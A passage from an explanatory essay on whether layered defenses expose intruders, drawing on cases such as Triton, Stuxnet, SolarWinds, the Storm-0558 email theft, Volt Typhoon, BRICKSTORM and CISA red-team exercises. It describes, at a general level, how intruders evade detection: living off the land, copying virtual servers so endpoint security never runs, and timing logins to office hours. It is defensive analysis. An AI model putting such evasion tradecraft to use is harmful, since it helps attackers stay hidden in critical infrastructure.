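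The intruders tried to learn from their mistakes. Several weeks after the August shutdown, they broke into a file server to look for records of how the refinery had responded, according to the indictment. In April 2019 FireEye announced that it had found the same group in another, unnamed industrial facility. There the group used new custom tools and spent almost a year in the networks before it gained access to the safety system's engineering workstation, according to a memo by CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions. That should have given defenders many chances to notice the group. If they did, they still failed to keep it off the workstation, which was the last computer before the safety controllers.

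### Stuxnet and the Polish energy sites

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, shows how an attacker can fake the signals from a physical process. It recorded normal readings and replayed them to the operators while it pushed the centrifuges outside their safe limits. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had rehearsed the attack by testing the malware on centrifuges of the same type. A country can install dozens of centrifuges in a laboratory for such a test, but replicating a refinery is far less feasible.

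The Iranians could see that centrifuges were breaking, but this model broke often anyway. Bad parts or poor workmanship were reasonable explanations, just as a mechanical fault was at Petro Rabigh. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, investigated why a customer's office computers in Iran kept restarting and found Stuxnet on them. The malware had spread far beyond Natanz, and its makers had hidden its effects on the centrifuges better than its side effects on Windows computers.

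In Poland the physical process played almost no part in detection. On December 29, 2025, attackers tried to destroy data and equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported in January 2026 that endpoint detection at the heating plant blocked the program the attackers used to try to wipe the computers. By then, the attackers had been in the plant's network for a long time and had stolen sensitive information about its operation. Any traces they left during that time had not led anyone to expel the attackers.

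The attackers entered the wind and solar farms' networks through edge devices that served as both firewall and remote access point. They then damaged controllers and communication equipment, which do not run endpoint detection. The farms kept producing electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them. The lost connection revealed the attack only after the damage had begun, as a ransom note does.

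So endpoint detection stopped the last step of the attack on the devices where it was installed, but did not protect the others. A safety system could not have helped much either, because the attackers broke the controllers without trying to push the process into a dangerous state. A physical process adds a layer of defense mainly against attackers who want to manipulate it and must get its behavior right without having practiced on it.

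Plants could make better use of that layer by opening a security investigation whenever a safety system shuts the plant down and nobody finds the cause. Such shutdowns are rare enough to investigate individually, unlike the 25,000 alerts a day that the analysts in Illinois received. The investigators would need to copy the controller's memory before anyone cuts the power, and to examine the computers that can program it. At Petro Rabigh, such an investigation in June might have found the intruders two months earlier, when they had tampered with only one controller.

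## SolarWinds and the State Department emails: two thefts caught by one extra alert

Copying emails damages nothing, so the victim may never learn of the theft unless someone's monitoring detects it. In 2020 and again in 2023, foreign spies stole from many American organizations at once. Each time, one victim followed up an alert that could easily have been a false alarm, and the investigation uncovered the whole campaign. These are two of the best cases for the claim that layered defenses make intruders detectable, although nearly all the other victims noticed nothing.

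### A back door in a software update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for monitoring and managing computer networks. Intruders broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They altered Orion before SolarWinds sent it out, so customers received a back door, a hidden means of access, inside a genuine update. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found altered copies of Orion from October 2019 and dates the first harmful updates to about March 2020. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a harmful update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector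 Response*.

The update got the intruders past several layers of defense at once. Customers trusted Orion, and Unit 42 points out that attacks through a trusted supplier can evade security tools tuned to trust well-known programs. Orion also needed to contact machines all over a network, so connections that would look odd from an office computer looked normal from an Orion server.

On most of these networks the intruders did almost nothing. FireEye's technical report of December 13, 2020 described a back door that lay dormant for up to two weeks and then disguised its messages as routine Orion traffic. The back door sent an outside server enough information to identify the organization, and the intruders chose which organizations to pursue. They went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to The Washington Times (2021), or roughly 0.6% of the customers who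 had received the update.

They were just as restrained inside the networks they chose. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told senators that they were active there for three hours on one day and a couple of hours on another, a week apart, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. CyberScoop reports that they searched for specific keywords and used a specific username and password for each account they breached. Microsoft reported in January 2021 that they gave their tools different names and settings on every machine. A defender who found one tool could not simply search the other machines for copies of it. Bejtlich had argued that discovery becomes more likely as an intrusion spreads, and these intruders took great care to weaken that effect.

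### The second phone

To log in to FireEye's network from outside, employees needed a password and a code from a registered phone. In late November 2020, FireEye's staff received an alert that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. Mandia (2021) said in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that such registrations are common when popular new phones come out. The staff followed up anyway and learned that the employee had not registered a new phone.

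The intruders had been in the network for several months by then and had gained access to the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defenses. FireEye released more than 500 countermeasures against them, and Mandia said in February 2021 that the company had seen no evidence of anyone using the tools. So the layer detected the intruders after a theft, but early enough to limit the harm.

The alert showed only that a stranger was using an employee's account. FireEye put more than 100 people to work almost around the clock to learn how the stranger had got in. Thousands of hours of forensic work led them to an Orion server, Mandia said in remarks quoted by The Record, and they examined 4,000 program files before they found the back door. FireEye told SolarWinds about it on December 12, almost nine months after the harmful updates began and nearly two years after the intruders entered SolarWinds.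 The next day it published instructions for finding the back door in other networks.

Few victims could have done all this. An ordinary company would probably have removed the phone, changed the password and closed the case, leaving the back door in place.

### Three earlier warnings

Other organizations had investigated the same back door months earlier without understanding what they had found. According to Kim Zetter's 2023 report in Wired, the US Justice Department noticed in May 2020 that a server running a trial copy of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar machine on the internet. The department called in Microsoft and Mandiant, which FireEye then owned. The investigators suspected a flaw in Orion and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers could not find one. Their exchange with SolarWinds ended in July, and a month later the department bought the software.

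That summer, the security company Volexity was investigating a break-in by the same intruders at an American think tank. It suspected the Orion server but could not work out how the intruders had used it, so it did not report its suspicion to SolarWinds.

Palo Alto Networks came closest to a clear success. On September 29, 2020, its Orion server contacted the intruders' address. Six days later the server downloaded a second malicious program, which endpoint detection blocked at once. The company's analysts isolated the server, found no sign of stolen data and notified SolarWinds. A second protection had stopped the intruders before they reached anything valuable, as layered defense is meant to do. However, this account comes from Palo Alto Networks, which sells the blocking software. Its analysts also thought the attack was an isolated incident until December 13, which left the intruders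 free to continue elsewhere.

These investigators had a trace, a record and a suspicion, but each saw only a problem with one server. SolarWinds was in the best position to connect the cases because it heard from both the Justice Department's investigators and Palo Alto Networks, but nobody connected them until FireEye analyzed the software.

Traces of the intruders also went unread in many other organizations' logs. When Unit 42 searched its records for requests to the intruders' address, it found them in every month from April to November 2020, with a peak in July. Nobody knew to search for that address before December. Mandia told Congress that the companies breached through SolarWinds didn't know about it until the police or a business partner notified them. Senator Mark Warner complained that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had missed the intruders too. FireEye's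 discovery is good evidence that a careful intruder can slip up, but the months of unread traces are evidence against relying on such mistakes to catch one.

### Forged tokens and Big Yellow Taxi

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email from 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the Secretary of Commerce and the US ambassador to China. American investigators link the group to China. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts.

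When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the service accepts in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw the service also accepted it for organizations' accounts, so the group could open essentially any mailbox on the service.

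A forged token let the intruders bypass most of the victims' own defenses. They needed no password, no registered phone and no malicious software on the victim's computers, so an alert like FireEye's would never have gone off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, following an early theory of Microsoft's, spent two days collecting victims' devices, but this did not help the investigation.

The intruders left a trace when they read the mail. Microsoft could log each time someone opened items in a mailbox, but it offered this log only to customers who paid for a premium license, as the State Department did. Drawing on three years of experience with odd mailbox access, the department's analysts had listed the applications that normally opened its mailboxes and written rules to flag departures from that pattern. They called one rule Big Yellow Taxi.

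The analysts noticed anomalies on June 15, and the rule raised several alerts on June 16. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal. The department rated the matter as moderate but contacted Microsoft the same day. By June 19, the department had established that an intruder had read six accounts.

The State Department detected its own breach very quickly. The earliest access it reported to the FBI was on June 13, two days before the first anomalies. The campaign as a whole went undiscovered for at least a month, since Microsoft dated the first access to May 15. It may have started even earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

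### One alarm among 22 organizations

The campaign was close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who gets a treatment. The same group used the same stolen key against 22 organizations within a few weeks. The State Department had the fuller log and an alert rule that used it. Few if any of the others had that log. The State Department raised the alarm, and Microsoft then identified the other 21.

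The Commerce Department did not have the log, so its analysts could not have used it to catch the intruders. Storm-0558 first accessed the department's data on June 6, and Commerce learned of this from Microsoft on June 23. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logging, but it could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them.

Incident statistics are biased toward intrusions that somebody noticed. The comparison also mostly avoids this bias, because Microsoft identified the victims by searching its own records for use of the stolen key. The search could still have missed victims from before the surviving logs begin.

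The State Department was better placed than the average victim to raise the alarm first. It had experienced analysts, and specialists from the cybersecurity agency CISA were already searching its network for intruders as part of a routine service. Its chance of being first was therefore higher than the 1 in 22 it would have had if all 22 organizations had been equally likely. Only one victim is known to have had both the log and the rule, so we cannot tell from this comparison how often the combination works. We also cannot tell whether the other victims would eventually have noticed, because the State Department's discovery cut the campaign short.

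The value of the log is also hard to separate from the value of the rule. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed this very large log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. In July 2023, after criticism from lawmakers, Microsoft agreed to offer enhanced logging at no extra charge, according to CIO Dive. That helps record the trace, but someone still has to write a rule and investigate its alerts.

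Victims may not believe even a direct warning. Some people whose personal accounts the group had read told the FBI they had dismissed Microsoft's notices as possible spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email looked fraudulent and changed his password without using its link. The FBI later told him that someone had broken into his account.

### Where to put an alert

FireEye and the State Department both watched for departures from their own normal activity, such as a second phone for an employee who had just one, or an application opening the department's mailboxes for the first time. Neither alert required anyone to have seen the intruders' tools before. Such rules are also hard to practice against. An attacker can buy a common antivirus program, or a safety controller like the one at Petro Rabigh, and practice on it, but can't buy a record of how the State Department normally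 uses its mailboxes. An intruder who has been inside for long enough might still learn that pattern.

The two alerts differ in how easily the intruders could have avoided them. The intruders at FireEye did not have to register a phone, and doing so was probably a mistake. In the case that Volexity investigated, the same group stole the secret behind a second-factor login system and computed the codes itself, as Unit 42 recounts. In other networks it stole the certificates used to sign tokens, which also let it get around the second factor.

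The State Department's rule covered an action that was much harder to avoid, because the intruders had come to read email and reading it created a log entry. CISA tested this by imitating the intrusion with its own tokens, since it did not have the stolen key. It concluded that the group could not have read the mail without creating log entries. A later examination of the intruders' software confirmed that the imitation was accurate, except that the intruders had forged their token.

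Even a record that intruders cannot avoid leaving may not look suspicious. If these intruders had made their requests resemble those of an application the officials used every day, the rule might not have triggered an alert, though it is unclear whether they could have done this. An alert on the intruder's goal is stronger than an alert on one possible route to it, but it still depends on the thief behaving differently from the owner.

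Some checks don't require judging what is normal. Google, for example, gives many of its login credentials a unique identifier and records it in a database when it issues them. A forged credential is missing from the database, however ordinary its user's behavior looks. Like contact with a decoy, its use has almost no innocent explanation. Microsoft had a similar test only after it revoked the stolen key, when any further use of the key had to be malicious. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the campaign itself if it had checked for tokens that its own system would not have produced.

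Checks like these partly solve the problem of false alarms, because even an alert that is nearly always false can be worth having if a quick question settles it. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees who each register a new phone every three years. That makes 1,000 alerts a year, or about four per working day, and a short message to the employee resolves most of them. Mailbox alerts take longer to resolve, because officials usually don't know whether someone else has opened their mail.

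### Weeks and months inside

Both discoveries came too late to prevent serious theft. Storm-0558 downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several of the accounts belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, which was already under way when the department confirmed the intrusion. The group then read six more of the department's accounts between June 21 and 24. The defenders knew about the intrusion by then, but only Microsoft could revoke the key, and it had not yet shut the group out.

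Microsoft ended the campaign by invalidating the key on June 24, eight days after the State Department's call, and soon saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes with deceptive emails. The SolarWinds intruders were harder to remove. In a January 2022 review, more than a year after the discovery, GAO still could not conclude that they had left every federal network that had downloaded the update, according to SC Media.

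Both discoveries also depended on one alert and on someone willing to investigate it. If FireEye's staff had assumed that the employee had bought a new phone, the theft might have gone on for many more months, since none of the other victims was close to explaining it. But large campaigns are easier to detect than small ones, even if every victim's defenses are poor, because any one victim can expose the whole campaign. Suppose each of the 109 or so organizations breached through SolarWinds had an independent 1% chance of working out what was happening. There would be a 67% chance that at least one would do so, or 96% if each had a 3% chance. A spy who broke into only one organization in the same way would face a 1% or 3% chance of detection.

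The intruders may have known this. Storm-0558 could open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's service but chose those of 22 organizations and a few hundred people. Microsoft believes the group weighed the information it wanted against the risk of detection. If so, the possibility of an alert protected many organizations that had no such alert. The group may also have had little interest in anyone else's mail, or too few people to read it.

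In both campaigns, the intruders prepared the theft at a supplier, where the victims' layers of defense could not help. For almost two years, SolarWinds did not find the intruders who were altering its software. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the stolen key, including one involving a secret quantum computer. Nine months later, it still did not know how or when the key had been taken, and it had no logs that could settle the question.

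## Volt Typhoon: intruders who use only the network's own tools

The SolarWinds theft depended on an altered software update, and the State Department theft on a stolen signing key. Few attackers could manage either. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, has stayed hidden for years using more ordinary methods. It breaks into the networks of American utilities, transport companies and telecom providers, steals an administrator's password, and then works mostly with the programs the administrators use. Its long stays are among the strongest evidence against the claim that intruders in a defended network reveal themselves, although many of its victims had weak defenses.

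### Why ordinary tools are hard to notice

Administrators need programs that list the accounts on a computer, run commands on another machine, copy databases and read logs. An intruder who lives off the land uses the same programs, with an administrator's password, to explore the network and steal more passwords.

Traditional antivirus software looks for malicious files, so it finds almost nothing when an intruder is living off the land. The programs the intruder uses are genuine and carry their maker's digital signature. Defenders also share clues from earlier attacks, such as file names and internet addresses, but these are of little use against an intruder who brings few files and can easily change the other clues.

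Endpoint detection often fails too, although it should do better because it monitors what programs do. A guide for defenders by CISA and its partner agencies (2024) gives several reasons. Some vendors assume that administration tools are safe, and some administrators ask for exceptions because they fear the detection software will block their work. Default settings often log too little detail to distinguish an intruder's commands from an administrator's. A detection rule may also match only the full form of a command and miss an abbreviation that does the same thing.

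An intruder who lives off the land usually still leaves traces, and the network may record them. But these records often trigger no alert, or trigger one that seems to come from a colleague's normal work. The intruder also doesn't have to develop any tools, so even an attacker who isn't worried about detection has a reason to use this method.

### Five years inside

Much of what is publicly known about Volt Typhoon's methods comes from CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory published in February 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and partners in four other countries. The American agencies had investigated break-ins at communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater organizations on the US mainland and in US territories, including Guam. In some networks, they found signs that the group had kept access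 for at least five years.

The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology in a future crisis or war, because its choice of victims and its behavior did not fit ordinary spying. To do this, the group has to keep its access until the crisis comes, which may take years.

Before an attack, the group studies the organization, its security measures and the people who run its network. It usually gets in through a flaw in an edge device, either a zero-day or one for which the maker has already published a fix. The group then connects through the VPN, as remote employees do. It obtains an administrator's password, logs in to the server that manages the network's accounts, and copies the database of scrambled passwords. It can work out the passwords on its own computers, where the victim cannot see the attempts. After that it does little except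 learn about the network and make sure its access still works.

A stay of five years may therefore involve few actions. In one network, the group probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. If each action carries an independent 2% risk of detection, as in the earlier example, an intruder who takes 30 actions has a 55% chance of escaping notice, whether the actions are spread over a week or five years. Long stays are weaker evidence against layered defense than they seem, at least when the intruder was mostly idle.

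An intruder has to repeat some steps to stay in a network. The group came back for fresh copies of the password database so that it always had valid accounts. Changing passwords regularly forces such an intruder to repeat one of the riskier steps of the attack, so this hardening measure also creates chances for detection.

The group left traces that defenders could have found. Copying the password database creates entries in a log that Windows computers keep for longer than their security logs. The intruders deleted some logs, but clearing a security log creates its own entry. CISA advises defenders to investigate every such entry because administrators rarely clear logs. In one case, a firewall's crash log contained signs of the original break-in. In another, the intruders' failed attempt to open an administrator's browsing history left an error message.

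The group also used software that was not already on the network. On one server it ran a well-known program for stealing passwords, and on others it installed software that relayed its connections to the outside. Antivirus software and endpoint detection could find the files for these programs.

### The call to Littleton

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments serve two Massachusetts towns with about 15,000 people. On Friday, November 17, 2023, an FBI agent called Nick Lawler, the general manager, and said the utility was one of about 200 organizations Volt Typhoon had broken into. Lawler told Lyons, who interviewed him for The Register, that he thought the call was a scam and hung up. He then called the FBI's Boston office, and the same agent answered.

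The intruders had been in the network since February 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*, so they had gone undetected for 262 to 289 days. Miller (2025) told a congressional commission on China that the figure was over 300 days. That is consistent with a February start only if it includes the month after the call, when federal officials left the intruders in place to watch them.

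The intruders got in through a flaw in the utility's firewall. The manufacturer had released a fix in December 2022, two months before the break-in, but the company that managed the utility's equipment still had not installed it in August 2023. The American Public Power Association, the utility's trade body, lists two more weaknesses: anyone with an administrator's password could reach the whole network, and the utility did not regularly change the passwords of important systems.

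The utility was installing a layer that might have detected the intruders, a set of network sensors from the industrial security company Dragos, under a government-funded program. Lyons dates the sensors to August 2023, while the trade association dates them to a month or two before the FBI's call. Dragos writes that its analysts started work earlier than planned because of the discovery, and then confirmed that the intruders were moving between computers close to the operational technology. So the sensors may have recorded the intruders for weeks before anyone examined the data.

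The sensors and logs became useful once people knew there was something to find. The sensors helped the utility work out where the intruders had gone, and Lawler said the break-in became real to him when he saw the activity logs. The companies that searched their old logs for the SolarWinds intruders' address had a similar experience. In both cases, the defenders did not recognize the intrusion until an outsider alerted them.

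The intruders stole data from the utility but no sensitive customer information. A Dragos expert told The Record that the intruders were looking for the layout and operating procedures of the power grid, which an attacker would need in order to know where to strike. Miller says they reached the operational technology itself, but MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, a summary of a Dark Reading article, says the separation between parts of the network kept them out. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the trade association's description of a network without such divisions. Perhaps the intruders got close to the controls and left them alone.

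CISA's advisory describes an unnamed water utility that may be Littleton. Over nine months, the intruders moved to a file server, the server that manages accounts, and two other management servers. On the last one, they looked through saved connections that potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

None of Littleton's own protections raised the alarm. The FBI had a list of 200 victims, which suggests that it had found something the break-ins had in common, perhaps the hijacked home and office routers through which the group connected. Again, the size of a campaign led to the discovery of intruders whom the victims would probably not have found themselves.

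### Did better defenses teach intruders to hide?

Hardening and endpoint detection may drive intruders toward stealth, which would make those who remain harder to detect. The defenses don't have this drawback if spies would have hidden anyway. The answer also affects whether to interpret the long stays as a side effect of good defenses or a sign of their absence.

The best evidence that defenses displace intruders comes from the BRICKSTORM campaign, named after the back door that was its main tool. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, describe how suspected Chinese spies installed it at American law firms, technology companies and business service providers. The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. This is about three times the 122-day median for spies in Mandiant's 2025 cases, though a few very long stays can pull an average far above the median.

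The spies put BRICKSTORM on firewalls, virtualization servers and other appliances that cannot run ordinary endpoint detection. Security teams often leave these devices unmonitored and out of central logging, and may not have a complete list of them. There is evidence of a version for Windows, where endpoint detection is common, but Mandiant has not found it in any of its investigations. One would expect this pattern if endpoint detection had made Windows computers too risky for the spies.

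The spies also worked around endpoint detection on servers. Many companies run their servers as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. In at least two cases, the spies used the software that manages these machines to copy a virtual server that held passwords. They then read the copy's files without switching it on, so the security software on it never ran. They would have had less reason to do this if that software had posed no threat to them.

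Other groups seem to choose devices for their lack of monitoring. Mandiant names two that deliberately target routers and VPN gateways and use the devices' own functions to capture passing traffic. They can get passwords and sensitive data this way without accessing an employee's computer.

However, defenses do not always push attackers toward quieter methods. Mandiant reports that the share of intrusions that began with a deceptive email fell to 6% in 2025 as automated filters improved, while the share that began with a deceptive phone call rose to 11%. A phone call bypasses the filter, but the employee who answers may become suspicious and report it. Attackers appear to go where defenses are weakest, which for spies has often been an unmonitored device.

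If displacement is right and strong defenses caused Volt Typhoon's stealth, the group should have been bolder where defenses were weak, but apparently it was not. CISA describes some of the group's victims as small organizations with limited security. One had left an administrator's account stored on an unpatched firewall, and the group tested manufacturers' default passwords on operational technology. At Littleton, the intruders were careful even though the network had an outdated firewall, few internal barriers and sensors that were only just being installed.

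This argument is not conclusive, because a group may learn its habits in well-defended networks and then use them everywhere. It cannot know in advance which small utilities have good monitoring, and exposure in one network can endanger its access to the others. But Volt Typhoon's purpose is enough to explain its caution, because a group that needs to keep its access until a war has to avoid notice even if the victim's only protection is an attentive employee.

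Edge devices also attract attackers because they can be reached directly from the internet and may store passwords. Prompt patching would have closed the hole at Littleton, but it can't stop attacks that begin before a fix exists. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its maker released a fix.

Long stays were also common before the recent campaigns. Mandiant's 2011 median was 416 days. But those intruders may have lasted because nobody was looking, rather than because they were careful, so we can't tell from the old figures how stealthy spies were before endpoint detection spread. A better test would compare the same group's behavior in networks with and without endpoint detection.

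Spies probably hid for reasons of their own, and endpoint detection then changed where they hid. The detours in the BRICKSTORM campaign are hard to explain otherwise. Basic hardening cannot have displaced many of Volt Typhoon's intruders, because so many victims lacked it. Endpoint detection is still worth having even if it leads some spies to hide on the firewall instead, because it shrinks the part of the network where they can work freely.

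### Recording what is normal

Defenders cannot ban the tools that run their network, so they try to learn how their staff use them. A behavioral baseline is a record of normal activity, such as which administrator runs which programs, from which computers and at what times. Software compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alert when something differs. CISA's guide also recommends sending logs to a central store where nobody can alter them, because an intruder with an administrator's password can otherwise delete the evidence.

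Baselines work best where normal activity is simple. Firewalls and similar appliances rarely need to contact the internet except to fetch updates and send crash reports, and they should rarely log in to an employee's computer. Yoder and colleagues therefore advise defenders to treat other connections from these appliances as suspicious. The known exceptions are few, such as a VPN device that looks up accounts or a scanner that checks for security flaws. The BRICKSTORM spies were well hidden on the appliances, but they had to steal emails and passwords by connecting to other systems, which kept logs.

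Copying a server also left a record in the management software. In an example from Yoder and colleagues, the intruders began the copy at 3:37 a.m. and deleted it 28 minutes later. They mostly made such copies between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is the working day in Beijing but evening and night in most of the United States. An alert for copies of password servers made outside office hours might have caught them, unless the company made its backups the same way.

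Administrators are much less predictable than firewalls. If 20 administrators each run 100 commands a day and 1% of those commands depart from the baseline, they set off 20 alerts a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If an intruder's few visits that year set off another 20, only about one alert in 250 comes from the intruder. Automated maintenance programs add more false alerts, and an organization's own AI agents may too.

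Hardening can make the baseline more useful. CISA's red teams, who attack organizations with permission, often find that every employee can run powerful administration tools. If a company allows only three people to use them, and only from certain computers, legitimate exceptions might fall to one a week, or 52 a year. If an intruder then set off five alerts, they would make up about one in 11 of the year's total. The restriction may not stop an intruder who has stolen the right password, but it makes attempts with a wrong password or from the wrong computer easier to notice.

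False alarms can do more than waste analysts' time. At the end of 2016, a Vermont utility's security system raised an alert when an employee checked email. The utility reported it to the federal authorities, and someone apparently leaked the report. The Washington Post then wrote that Russian hackers had penetrated the US power grid, as Fortune (2017) recounts. Nobody had hacked the grid or the utility. A manager who has been through this might well hesitate to report the next alert.

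The State Department's Big Yellow Taxi rule is the clearest success of this approach in the cases so far, but it is a single example. The most effective way to find the BRICKSTORM back door on appliances has been the more traditional method of searching the devices and their backups for patterns in the malware's code. Yoder and colleagues recommend this method, and several Mandiant customers found the back door with it. The search could start only after someone had found the first copies of the malware. It also works only against intruders who bring malware, though it can detect them even after they delete it if an old backup still contains a copy.

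A patient intruder can also study the baseline. Volt Typhoon extracted records of successful logins, probably to learn when and how employees normally work. CISA thinks the group sometimes used stolen passwords only during office hours, to avoid alerts about unusual login times. If the defender starts recording after the intruder has arrived, the baseline may include the intruder's visits as normal activity. This is a serious risk with intruders who have stayed for five years.

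### The campaigns in 2026

Volt Typhoon is still active. In October 2026, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecom company Lumen, described a system they call Silent Train, which Volt Typhoon has used since late 2023 to hide where its connections come from. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group links hijacked home routers, internet-connected devices and company equipment into a chain and works through it for about four hours on average. The group then takes the chain apart and can build a new one from other devices in less than two minutes.

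Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including telecom providers, defense contractors, universities, and organizations in water, energy and transportation. The researchers warn that this count is incomplete because the chains disappear quickly. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities.

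Volt Typhoon's shift to Silent Train is a clearer case of displacement than most, although a police operation caused it rather than a victim's defenses. In early 2024, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted an earlier network of hijacked routers, the KV Botnet, and Volt Typhoon then relied more heavily on Silent Train. The group had started building such chains before the disruption, so it had probably prepared for the loss. Silent Train is harder to take down because it has no fixed set of devices. Its victims are also harder to link because they share no relay for long, which weakens the advantage investigators may have had at Littleton.

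In April 2026, CISA and agencies in several other countries warned that Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups were hiding behind hijacked home and office devices (Bloomberg Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026). In August, US authorities disrupted another China-backed operation that had used such devices for years against critical infrastructure and federal agencies (Jones, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, 2026).

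### The price of staying hidden

Stealth slows intruders down. At the water utility in CISA's advisory, Volt Typhoon reached four servers in nine months, whereas the intruders CrowdStrike tracked in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine. Some of this slowness is a choice, because a group waiting for a war has no need to hurry. But intruders who log in only during American office hours to blend in can't use about two-thirds of the day, and operators in China would have to work at night. Even an alert that never goes off can restrict intruders in this way if they expect it.

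Stealth limits what intruders can reach inside a network. Spies who stay on a firewall can see only the traffic that passes through it, and to reach a particular mailbox or server they must move into better-monitored parts of the network. But stealth has not kept Volt Typhoon from breaking into hundreds of organizations. By using more staff and equipment, a government can apparently be cautious and still attack many victims.

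Intruders who live off the land are also limited to the tools they find on each network, and they must learn to use them. Volt Typhoon's operators repeated and adjusted commands, which suggests that this takes trial and error. The BRICKSTORM spies brought their own malware, but that required extra work of a different kind. Mandiant never saw them use the same sample or control address against two victims. This separation was meant to keep the discovery of one intrusion from exposing the rest. Michael Horka, who led the Silent Train research, was struck by how much work went purely into making the operation difficult to discover and trace.

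Volt Typhoon's presumed purpose is to disrupt services such as water and power. People would notice the disruption, but too late to prevent the damage. Defenders therefore have to find the group in the years before any attack, when its activity is least noticeable.

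## Red-team exercises: what defenders notice when the attack is a test

Nobody knows how many intruders like Volt Typhoon remain undiscovered, so real incidents cannot show what share of an intruder's actions defenders miss. In an exercise, the red team records its actions. Attackers and defenders can later compare that record with the alerts and count the missed actions, even if nobody noticed the team.

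Exercises have biases of their own. A red team usually has months rather than years, risks no punishment and must avoid doing damage. Organizations that ask for a test may take security more seriously than most. CISA publishes unusually detailed accounts of its exercises, but it may have chosen the most instructive ones.

### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023, CISA's red team broke into a large civilian agency of the US government in an exercise called SILENTSHIELD. A few contacts at the agency knew about the test, but its network defenders did not. For about five months, the team imitated spies working for a foreign government. CISA reports in its advisory on the exercise that the defenders had not detected the team by the time it revealed itself. The team then spent three months helping them work out what they had missed, using logs it had left intact for this purpose.

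Two layers slowed the team down. It first got in through a web server that the agency had failed to patch for three months, and took over a group of servers running the Solaris operating system. It stayed on those servers for months but could not cross into the agency's Windows network because it had no passwords that worked there. The team eventually reached a Windows computer by sending an employee a deceptive email. An identity management system, which controls how people use accounts, then blocked several common ways of reusing stolen credentials.

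The team got around this layer with accounts that the agency had never enrolled in the system. The passwords for these accounts were in a file that a former employee had left on an open shared drive, and nobody had changed them for more than eight years. The team used the accounts to take over the whole Windows network, and from there it moved into another federal organization.

The team left many traces, and some of them raised alerts. Endpoint detection quarantined several of its tools, including the first program it delivered by email, but the defenders did not always read those alerts as part of their daily routine. One afternoon, a bug in one of the team's programs caused 8 GB of continuous network traffic, which no tool flagged as unusual. The Solaris servers' administrators noticed strange behavior and investigated it for weeks without the security operations center knowing. The team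 watched their investigation and reinstalled its program elsewhere. The agency's forensics staff wrote a report on how someone had broken into the Solaris servers, but did not establish how far the intruder had gone.

These inquiries probably took place during the first five months. If so, "undetected" means that several people each noticed part of the attack and nobody put the parts together. Most of the failures came at the fourth of the five steps to detection, recognizing an attack, but others came earlier. The agency kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days and moved some into storage without analyzing them. The defenders did not monitor which internet addresses their computers looked up, because they believed their parent organization was doing it. At Petro Rabigh, the security staff did not monitor the safety controllers because of a similar division of labor.

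The defenders also searched too narrowly. After finding one of the team's programs, they wrote rules that found several similar ones but none of the team's six other control systems. They were used to catching the agency's own red team, which always attacked in much the same way, and had apparently learned to recognize mainly that team's methods.

Once the defenders began reading endpoint alerts promptly, they caught new attempts at lateral movement. This suggests that the agency already owned much of the technology it needed. But by then the defenders knew that a red team was in the network, so reading alerts promptly may not fully explain the improvement.

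### Two operators of critical infrastructure

An organization can harden its network well and still be very poor at detecting intruders. CISA (2023) describes a three-month red-team exercise in 2022 at a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. The team found no easy way in at any of more than three million internet addresses, so it had to rely on phishing emails. It stole the scrambled passwords of 610 service accounts, which programs use to log in, but could not crack any. A request for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time before it could reach another.

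Yet the team moved between several sites and gained full control of many workstations without any sign that the operator had noticed. A login that stops at the second proof of identity may well mean that someone is using a stolen password. That check stopped the team, but the operator apparently still did not detect the team.

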